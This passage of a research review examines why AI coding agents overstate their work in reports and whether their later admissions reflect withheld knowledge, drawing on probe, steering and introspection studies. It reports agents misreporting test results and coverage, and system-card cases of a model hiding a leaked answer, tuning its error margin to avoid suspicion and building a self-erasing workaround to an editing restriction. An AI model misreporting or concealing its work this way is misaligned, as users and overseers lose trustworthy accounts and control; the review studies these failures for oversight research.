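The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. Every case in the collection ends in an admission, so the collection cannot show how often agents admit a false claim when challenged. It also leaves out errors that users never noticed.

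To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 reports against the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of sessions, but Yang and colleagues used a much stricter standard and counted any claim, even a minor one, that the record contradicted or that went beyond what the record supported.

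In one of the challenged cases, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after this, and found that it discarded every block of database instructions because each one began with a comment.

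The new-inference reading explains the discovery well. The agent had to trace what the routine would do with its input, and the failed restart gave it a reason to do so. The account contains no sign that it had noticed the fault earlier. But the agent's report was also too certain. It promised that the tables would exist when no one had yet seen the repaired program start. The agent could have recognised that the result was unconfirmed without finding the bug.

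Across the cases, handling a challenge took a median of 19 tool calls (commands, file edits and similar actions) and three messages from the user. The count includes repairs and tests of those repairs, so it doesn't measure the effort of finding the flaw. In the to-do case, the agent found its mistake by listing one directory, but Yang and colleagues also counted the work of correcting the number in a project file and delivering the corrected file.

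### Flaws that need a glance, a tally or a new test

Sorting the flaws by what the agent would have had to do to see them makes the two readings easier to compare. The table gives examples from Smyth and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues. The claim about passing tests comes from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 real coding sessions.

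| What it takes to see the flaw | Claim in the report | What the record contained |
|---|---|---|
| A glance | All tests pass | Text searches of the test files, but no test run |
| A glance | The agent read all 240 proofs | One opened proof |
| A tally | The agent read all 221 program files | 175 opened files |
| A tally | There are 14 pending to-do items | Six old items and four new ones |
| A new test | A plugin should start normally | A successful test with a stand-in for the real program |

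When a flaw is visible at a glance, the approval-seeking reading is the simpler explanation. An agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs needs almost no computation to see that it hasn't read them all. The new-inference reading therefore requires the further assumption that the agent never looked back at its record.

An experiment with shorter tasks shows that models sometimes acknowledge obvious failures. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as account balances, that it could get only from a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the tool hadn't supplied, repeated an unusable value without a warning, or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool reported an error, none of the answers were dishonest under a prompt typical of deployed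 systems. When the tool's reply was marked as successful but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest.

So this model reliably reported failures when they were clearly labelled and it had just received them. Greenblatt's agent also received explicit errors, but as part of a larger job. It may have lost track of them, or its training on longer tasks may have favoured clean reports. We can't tell which from this experiment, since it used a different model and much shorter tasks.

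Sethi and colleagues also told the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. This one-sentence instruction reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%, so the model could recognise nearly all of the failures when it had to classify them. The instruction may have prompted a check that the model would otherwise have skipped, as the new-inference reading suggests, or made it acceptable to report failure, as the approval-seeking reading suggests.

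Some flaws take a tally to find. An agent that has opened 175 of 221 files has to compare two long lists to find the other 46. It may never do this while writing a summary, and could first notice the gap when it reasons for longer at review. The to-do case fits this explanation particularly well, because reporting 14 items instead of ten didn't obviously make the work look better.

Some of these mistakes come from matching a real result to the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked numbers in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. An agent that checked only whether a number appeared in its files would miss most of these errors. The finding doesn't rule out approval-seeking, because an agent could choose the wrong run if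 its result looked better.

In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Miscounting therefore cannot explain most of the overclaims, because it would have made false claims most common when only a few files were missing. Either the agents wrote about their coverage without counting, or they made the claim despite knowing about the gap.

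The new-inference reading is strongest for flaws that need a new test, because the evidence doesn't exist until someone runs it. In the plugin case, the agent had tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, and the test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The plugin hung when the user tried it in the real program, and the agent could not have been withholding that result. The approval-seeking reading can still explain why an agent stops after a narrow test and writes a confident report, since training might reward both. The database fault is similar. It came to light only after the restart failed, though careful reading of the code could have revealed it earlier.

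### When evidence in context goes unused

For the first two kinds of flaw, the new-inference reading depends on agents failing to consult records they already have. In their proof-review task, for example, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with the faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

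Agents also neglect evidence in this way when using it would help them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed. In 41 runs, an agent had this evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but did not act on it. Agents acted on the evidence in only about 12% of the runs that contained it. Most of these tasks had a correct answer, so ignoring the evidence made success less likely. However, the agents belonged to older systems, and an agent that never mentions evidence may still have noticed it.

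The position of a message can also affect whether a model responds to it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) placed the same tool errors in different parts of a conversation and found that the placement changed what 13 open models did next, such as whether they retried the failed action or gave up. The study tested recovery from errors, not reporting, but it is further evidence that a model may not use an error message in its context.

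In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This imbalance fits approval-seeking better than simple carelessness, which should sometimes lead agents to understate their work as well.

An agent could also contradict the record by writing its report from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the actions that agents planned, the actions they took and the actions their reports implied. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. An agent that did less than it planned would then overstate its work without noticing the gap. The researchers do not take the pattern as evidence of intent, and they leave open whether it comes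 from training or from how agents summarise.

Agents can use the record of their work when someone asks about it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied coding sessions at several points and asked the agents questions about their own work. The agents answered 93.6% correctly without running any commands. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly, and one that read the full record answered 92.7%. So the agents could retrieve nearly everything the questions covered, but they had almost no advantage over a model reading the same record for the first time.

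These figures don't measure how often agents hide flaws. Each question directed the agent to a particular fact, and a useful report has to leave out many details. Human annotators also judged that more than half of the missing information was about subjects the report had mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question.

In one of the sessions, the agent was working on Django, the website framework, and worked out that some sites could return a server error after a user changed their password and then visited from another device. The user had asked it to assess the remaining risks, but its reports did not convey the conditions that would cause the error. The agent had identified these conditions before it finished reporting, so explaining them later would have meant repeating an earlier conclusion rather than reaching a new one. It may have left them out because they made the repair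 look worse, or because it considered them too rare or too detailed to include.

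## What internal states show while the flawed output is being written

A model can represent a flaw in its work without writing anything about it. Neither the record of the information it received nor its reasoning trace would show this, but researchers with access to the network can look for it in the numbers the model computed while producing the work.

### Linear probes and AUROC

At each token, every layer of a network outputs a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that an answer is wrong:

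probability of an error = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on examples they know to be right or wrong, then test the probe on new examples. The language model stays unchanged.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of activations can recover the information. A model may hold the same information in a more complicated form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. It's also possible for a probe to succeed because it has learned some other property that tends to accompany errors. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual precaution, which is to keep the probe simple and compare it with a control.

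Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen flawed output than to a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly give 1.

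Like d′, AUROC measures how well the evidence separates flawed from sound work, regardless of the threshold for reporting a flaw. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d′ of 2.6, about what Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved as a code reviewer, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97.

### Wrong answers the model could have corrected

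Suppose a user asks for a politician born in New York City and the model answers "Hillary Clinton". In a separate conversation, the same model correctly says that Clinton was born in Chicago. The model had the stored knowledge to reject its first answer, but it may or may not have represented that answer as wrong while writing it.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested these two possibilities. They asked three models to name people with a given profession and birthplace, and to name the celebrity child of a given lesser-known parent. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked about the facts separately. They then put the answer at the start of the model's reply, let the model continue, and counted how often it took the answer back without being asked to check.

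| Model | Wrong answers retracted, birthplace questions (%) | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2 | 1.5 |

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions. The three smaller models rarely retracted correct answers. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often retract answers as they reason, so these rates don't apply to most current agents.

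To find out what the models represented when they answered, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 answers, half of them wrong, to other general-knowledge and science questions. None of these examples involved retraction. The researchers then applied the probes to the hidden state immediately after each answer in their own test.

The probes were poor at separating the models' wrong answers from correct ones, but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. They rated many of the wrong answers as correct when the model gave them, and the model usually did not retract those answers.

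Yang and Jia call the probe's score the model's momentary belief, and conclude that this belief often conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. This favours the new-inference reading for these errors. The models failed to retract mainly because they did not represent the answer as wrong, and when asked a separate question, they used knowledge they had not used before.

Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about an answer barely predicted whether it would retract that answer. Three measures of uncertainty, such as how much its answers varied when it tried the same question five times, predicted retraction with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533, where 0.5 is chance.

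### Changing the belief

A probe can predict retraction without reading anything that causes it. To test for a causal effect, Yang and Jia took the average hidden state after correct answers and subtracted the average after wrong ones. They then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference, v, at the last token of a new answer:

h′ = h ± αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting v, which makes the state more like the one after a wrong answer, led the models to retract more than 70% of answers. Adding v reduced retractions to almost zero. Researchers call this kind of intervention *steering*.

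Steering did not make the models better at recognising their mistakes. On the birthplace questions, it led Llama-3.1-8B to retract 93% of its wrong answers, but nearly half of the answers it retracted were correct. Since half of all the answers in this test were correct, the model was retracting almost indiscriminately. The experiment shows that the direction v influences whether a model retracts an answer, but not that v encodes which answers are wrong.

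Steering had its effect partly by changing whether the model kept writing after it answered. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to birthplace questions. When the researchers subtracted v, it almost never stopped there, and often went on to mention the person's profession or birthplace, which could expose the mistake.

Adding the word "is" after the answer, to keep the model writing, raised Llama's retraction rate on birthplace questions from 26% to 57% but made no real difference on the celebrity questions. Like "Wait" in Tsui's experiment, "is" contains no information about the error. But if the model continues with "is a politician born in Chicago", its context then includes the fact that contradicts its answer. The wording of the question also mattered. Llama retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began with "Can you name", but only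 6% when it ended with "Just name one".

Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow each answer with a statement of whether it was correct, and its retraction rate on birthplace questions rose to 85%. The original probes also separated right from wrong answers better when applied to the trained model. So the training seems to have improved the model's internal representation of whether its answers were correct, as well as its tendency to report errors. OpenAI's confession training may have worked in a similar way.

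One of Yang and Jia's results complicates their conclusion. They trained another probe on Llama's right and wrong answers to birthplace questions, and it classified such answers with 82% accuracy. So the hidden state did contain information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the general probes mostly missed it. That information may not concern truth, because the models had produced too few correct answers and the researchers added some from a reference list. The probe might partly have learned to recognise less famous names. In any case, the model rarely used the information to correct itself.

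The findings may also apply only to short factual answers. In a small test on school mathematics, the researchers steered Llama near the first mistake in each of 188 wrong solutions. Llama then reached the right answer in 38% of cases when they subtracted v and in 18% when they added it. Some of the improvement therefore came from disturbing the calculation, regardless of direction.

### Signs of error in mathematical reasoning

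Other probes suggest that models represent their errors much more often than Yang and Jia's results imply. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve competition mathematics problems step by step. They then trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the final answer was wrong, and tested it on 200 new problems. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

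| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the solution | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.82 |
| Probe after the first step | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.67 |
| Word frequencies in the first step | 0.59 |

The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model expressed high confidence while the probe gave a high error score. Yuan and colleagues describe this as the model concealing what it knows. If they are right, this supports the approval-seeking reading, because the sign of failure was present before anyone asked the model about its answer, and asking directly revealed only part of it.

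But Qwen2.5-3B gave unusually strong results. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. It was 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, but only in cross-validation on the 100 training problems. In a separate analysis of 89 problems, even Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the solution.

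### Difficulty or a specific flaw

A probe could score well by detecting hard problems, because models get more of those wrong. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had each model solve 50 problems five times and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The last column below shows an approximate AUROC, calculated from d with the bell-curve formula.

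| Model | AUROC across problems | Cohen's d within problems | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 (training problems) | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0.85 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

Most of the high figure for Qwen2.5-3B therefore seems to come from differences between problems. What remains suggests that some models represent something about how a particular attempt is going. The evidence is limited because only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts. The reasoning model had 14, and its result went in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant.

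A probe can predict failure even before the model starts writing. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 programming tasks and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each task description. From that state alone, a probe predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

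The length of the task descriptions partly explains the result, since length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still scored 0.842. He did not control for task difficulty, which ranged from easy to hard.

Because no program existed yet, the probe could at most have detected that the model represented itself as likely to fail, not that it represented a particular bug. A student may likewise see that an exam question covers a chapter she skipped without knowing which line of her answer will be wrong. If she later finds a wrong sign, she learns something new, but she could already have warned the examiner that the whole answer was doubtful. A model that delivers a program without such a warning may be leaving out something it represented.

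*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* reports that probes on an agent's hidden state could similarly predict the outcome of an edit the agent would make many steps later. These predictions too could reflect the difficulty of the task rather than foresight.

A careful reader of the work may also be able to detect much of what probes detect. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained a small network to judge answers from hidden states and from attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The network achieved AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics for four models, including reasoning models.

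The version trained on Qwen3-1.7B could also judge answers by a reasoning model more than twice its size. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model's own internal states. Those states therefore added little, and most of the signal cannot have been information that only the larger model had. Yuan and colleagues' comparison with word frequencies would miss such a signal, because word counts don't capture the reasoning in an argument.

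### Information that goes unused

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe's signal to improve answers, and none worked well.

Steering hidden states away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 6 points. Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave that model 62% correct answers, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Asking it to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, while revising only the wrong answers raised accuracy by 1 point. Mixing in hidden states from a correct attempt lowered accuracy the most. An equal mix made the text incoherent, so accuracy on a set of problems fell from 65% to zero.

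Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it. Their tests measured only whether the answers improved. A model could use such a signal to decide what to tell the user and still be unable to solve the problem, so the failure to improve answers does not rule out that the model detected an error and did not report it.

Errors that researchers plant in a conversation are easier to study because their location is known. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 1,400 versions of 500 arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. In 900 of those versions, they replaced one of the earlier answers attributed to the model with a wrong one, such as a number that was one too high or ten times too large. They then had the model continue.

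Across five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished conversations with a planted error from those without one, with AUROCs above 0.98. When the researchers left one kind of error out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. The probes were therefore not limited to the kinds of error they were trained on, but they may have used surface cues, since the planted number was part of the text.

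The models' replies gave almost no sign of this. None of the four standard models hedged in any of its 258 responses, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasoned before answering hedged in only 1–2%. Similarly, an agent that reports success despite an error message in its context could be representing the error internally without showing any sign of it in the report.

But the probes could not predict which planted errors would cause a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The standard models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without a planted error, so an error could change the outcome in relatively few cases. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the suspicious step, the probe flagged errors much less often, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. The researchers claim only that the information is decodable, not that the models use it.

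Models sometimes fail to use information that nobody could plausibly have rewarded them for hiding. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) told models that one key had the value "apple" and then that a second key had the value "banana", with meaningless text after each. When asked for the first key's value, the models often gave the wrong one.

When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe trained on such cases could often recover the correct one from the hidden state. At a distance of 256 tokens, it did so 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The hidden state usually still contained the correct value, but the model failed to route it to the output.

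With gaps of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct value closer to the question, it got 399 right. A user's follow-up question may help in a similar way if it leads an agent to reopen an old file or restate part of its record, because the relevant fact then appears close to where the agent needs it. The agent would answer correctly the second time without having concealed anything the first time.

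Yang and Jia's steering experiment came closest to testing for withheld knowledge, since it changed what models said about their answers. But it altered the hidden states artificially, and the unaltered states gave little sign that the models were suppressing errors they had recognised.

### Misreports by Claude models

Most of these experiments used small models and short tasks. Anthropic has examined internal states during actual misreports by two of its frontier models, and the cases differ sharply.

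Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes misrepresented what a tool had returned, usually when the result was wrong or surprising. In one test, the correct answer to a math problem was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model told the user the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic's researchers looked for *features*, patterns in the hidden state that tend to appear with a particular concept. They found some related to bugs and deception, so they checked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. To do this, they built an *attribution graph*, which traces how features influence one another and the output.

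The graph suggested that the model had already computed 491 while reading the problem, before it used the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's 492 when the model wrote its reply. The researchers concluded that the model had used its own calculation instead of the tool's output and had not intended to deceive.

After the model wrote the number, features related to deception and mistakes became active. The researchers had trained a copy of the model to put hidden states into words, and it described the reply as deceptive. When they had Opus 4.6 continue the conversation as the user, it wrote messages such as "hmm, are you sure?"

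The model seems to have recognised the false statement just after making it, before anyone questioned it. It had not recognised the error when it wrote the number, as the new-inference reading predicts. But the model did not correct the statement afterwards, which fits the approval-seeking reading. It might also have continued out of habit, like the models in Tsui's experiment that did not correct errors in their own replies.

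Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains much clearer evidence of withheld knowledge, from an early version of the model. In one task, the model was not supposed to read certain database records because they contained the answer. While fixing another problem, it ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results.

No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so it probably found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from. It also gave a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

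Here the model represented the problem before it delivered the work, and this influenced what it chose to show. The written reasoning already revealed much of the plan, so the internal evidence mainly confirmed it. The internal evidence added more in a second case, where the model worked around a restriction on editing files and designed the workaround to remove itself afterwards. The model gave the plausible technical reason that removing it would keep later file comparisons clean, but features related to concealment were active as it wrote the code.

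Both cases came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes such cases as rare and has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version. The cases show that a frontier model can knowingly hide a problem with its work, but we can't infer much from them about how often ordinary omissions are deliberate.

Anthropic also tested whether training after pretraining had made such behaviour more likely. The researchers took records of misconduct by trained models, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the final version continue them. The final version was more likely to cheat on tasks or exceed its instructions, but modestly less likely to deceive or conceal. The researchers traced some of the bad behaviour to training examples that had reinforced something very similar.

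The increase in cheating fits the view that training rewards apparent success, and the link to particular examples suggests specific habits more than a general aim. The decrease in concealment fits that view less well. But the comparison is rough, because the pretrained model may have just continued misconduct already under way in the records.

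## Comparisons that separate new inference from withheld knowledge

Few researchers outside the companies that build the most capable models can examine those models' internal states. Those without access can still investigate whether a model's admission of a flaw comes from withheld knowledge or new inference by changing one feature of the review at a time and comparing the model's answers. A comparison helps only if the two explanations predict different results. Both predict that a model will usually admit a flaw when a user asks about it, so the admission alone does not distinguish them.

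### How much one admission reveals

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model withheld a flaw and that it hadn't noticed the flaw before the review. A model that withheld the flaw would admit it when asked with probability 0.9. A model that hadn't noticed it would find and admit it with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of withheld knowledge after a result = odds before × (probability of the result if the model withheld the flaw ÷ probability if it had not noticed it)

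An admission multiplies the even odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. This raises the probability of withheld knowledge from 50% to only 53%.

Now suppose the researcher had first let the model choose between a limited inspection and a thorough one, as in the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B. A model that was withholding the flaw would choose the limited inspection with probability 0.7, and a model that hadn't noticed it would do so with probability 0.2. If the model chooses the limited inspection and later admits the flaw, the odds that it was withholding the flaw become 1.125 × 3.5, or about 3.9, a probability of 80%. The choice of inspection alone would give 78%, so the later admission adds little.

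These numbers are illustrative, and the multiplication assumes that the two results are independent under each explanation. Repeating a question usually breaks this assumption. Treating ten admissions of the same flaw as independent would raise the probability to 76%, but a model that has admitted the flaw once will probably admit it again under either explanation.

### Memory and reconstruction

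When a model's review of its own output includes an admission, the model might seem to be recalling a doubt that it never wrote down, as a person may when she looks back on last week's work.

As a model processes each token, every layer computes numbers that the model can use when it processes later tokens. Software usually stores these numbers in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them. The numbers depend only on the network's weights and the tokens up to that point. If the software deletes the cache and feeds in the same tokens again, the model computes the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

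A reviewer may therefore have access to more than the written text. If the model internally represented a doubt at some point in the text, rereading the same tokens recreates that representation, which the model can use when it answers. Barak and colleagues say that confessions can likewise draw on unwritten reasoning from the original answer.

A fresh copy of the model, given the same tokens, has the same information as the copy that did the work, so comparing the two cannot separate memory from new inference. The comparison is informative only if the researcher removes something from the fresh copy's context, such as the reasoning trace.

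Removing the reasoning trace also changes how the model processes the answer itself. The model wrote the answer with the reasoning in context, so its internal states at each word could reflect that reasoning. When it rereads the answer without the reasoning, it computes new states from less text. It then loses any doubt that arose in the reasoning, unless the remaining text leads it to that doubt again.

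Whether this happens depends on the model and on the developer's settings. Besides the recent Opus models, Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Sonnet models from 4.6 onward, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models as keeping the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Developers can override a model's default in either direction.

OpenAI treats each request as independent, so the developer's software has to supply the earlier conversation in some form. According to *Conversation state*, some models can also read the available reasoning from earlier turns if the developer turns on a setting. *Using GPT-6* lists this as a GPT-6 feature. So the example in OpenAI's older guide, where the software discards the reasoning after each step, no longer describes every system.

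Changing models can also remove reasoning. If a user switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-conversation, Opus can't read Fable's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface leaves it out without an error. If Fable noted a flaw in the output while reasoning, Opus would have to work it out from the visible text.

### Experiments on introspection

Rebuilt states can contribute to an admission only if a model can use them to answer questions about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this on Anthropic's models by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asking whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

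A model asked whether it meant to say a word could work out again what it would have said, or it could consult its earlier internal states, where it had prepared its next word. To test which, Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal states at positions before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having said it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern made the model less likely to disown the word. Adding it only at the later question did not have a similar effect.

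A model's answer about its own output can therefore depend on its state before it produced that output, and knowledge of a flaw could affect a later admission in the same way. But the task was narrow, with one out-of-place word and an artificial change to the model's states. The model also explained an intention that the researcher had planted, which is a reason to distrust a model's account of why it didn't mention a flaw.

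Lindsey also asked models whether they detected a concept added to their states. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the added concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an added concept, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on large open models and found that the models could detect an added concept even when they could not reliably name it. They often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Perhaps a model can similarly detect that something is wrong while it works but identify the flaw only at review. Its admission would then combine memory and new inference.

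Training also affects these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be. They conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. A model with less post-training might represent a problem but be unable to report it.

An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), compared how well different models could predict one model's behaviour. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number would be even, and trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. However, models struggled to predict their own behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, which are closer to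 the work in most admissions.

A model's advantage in predicting itself might come from similarity rather than introspection, because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves.

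Researchers can also test models' self-knowledge through their choices, without asking them about themselves. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026), models could answer a hard question or pass it to a simulated teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Many models were more likely to pass the teammate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. This held even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of at most about 0.3 to 0.5. Models can therefore act on a sign of doubt before answering, at least when doing so helps their score. Such a sign indicates that an answer may be wrong but does not identify the mistake.

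In another of Ackerman's games, a model was told that its answer was wrong and had to replace it without seeing what it had answered. An interim report on the games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, describes a control in which the model was told instead that its response had been "lost in transmission". This measured how often models changed their answers without being told they were wrong. A study of admissions needs a similar control, because a model may describe its work differently the second time even if nobody suggests that anything is wrong.

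### Reviewing its own work and another model's

To test whether a model's internal states help it confess, Barak and colleagues suggest checking whether confessions are more accurate about the model's own transcript than about another model's. They raised this as an open question in January 2026 and did not report a result.

A fair version needs two models that each review both sets of work. The percentages below are invented.

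| Reviewer | Flaws found in model A's work | Flaws found in model B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 65% |

On average, the two models find 67.5% of the flaws in their own work and 57.5% of the flaws in each other's, an advantage of 10 percentage points. Using all four results keeps a stronger reviewer or an easier set of flaws from being mistaken for self-knowledge.

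This advantage could still come from familiarity. Model A may interpret its own programming style better than B does, without drawing on anything it represented while programming. Following Song, Mahowald and Hu, the researcher should choose a model B that is as similar to A as possible, ideally one that differs only in its random starting weights. Model A may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the flaw, which would reduce its advantage. Finding no advantage could therefore mean that the two effects cancelled out.

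Each transcript should stay in the model's own turn, with everything that came before it. If the researcher pastes the work into a user message, the model reads it after different text and does not rebuild its original states. This would also label the work as the user's, which matters because models correct more errors in a user's message than in their own replies.

A model may treat work differently if it identifies the work as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether earlier messages in a conversation were "me" or "not me". Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to answer "me" for successful programming runs than for failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", even for most of its own successful runs.

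Some of the clues were unrelated to the content of the work. Software that reloaded GPT-5.2's conversations inserted hidden formatting tags into the messages, and Claude Opus 4.5's output mentioned the tags as a sign of who had written the messages. Removing the tags substantially changed the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that apparent recognition of authorship partly reflects superficial clues. A researcher comparing confessions should make the formatting identical and separately measure whether each model identifies the work as its own.

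The reviewers also need the same access to the original reasoning. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviews a conversation by Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's interface, it doesn't receive Fable's reasoning, whereas Fable can read its own. Fable might then find more flaws because it had more text. Researchers can avoid this problem with open-weight models because they control everything in the context.

Xu and colleagues' study of coding sessions came close to this comparison. Agents answered questions about their own sessions barely better than another model that read the same record, but the questions were about particular facts and did not require finding flaws.

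A clear advantage would show that something beyond the visible words helped the model find the flaw. It would not prove that the model had withheld the flaw, because a model can have such information without using it when deciding what to report. Finding no advantage would favour new inference as the explanation for subtle flaws, but it would be weak evidence about obvious ones, such as an unopened file, because any reader of the record could find them.

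### Eight review conditions

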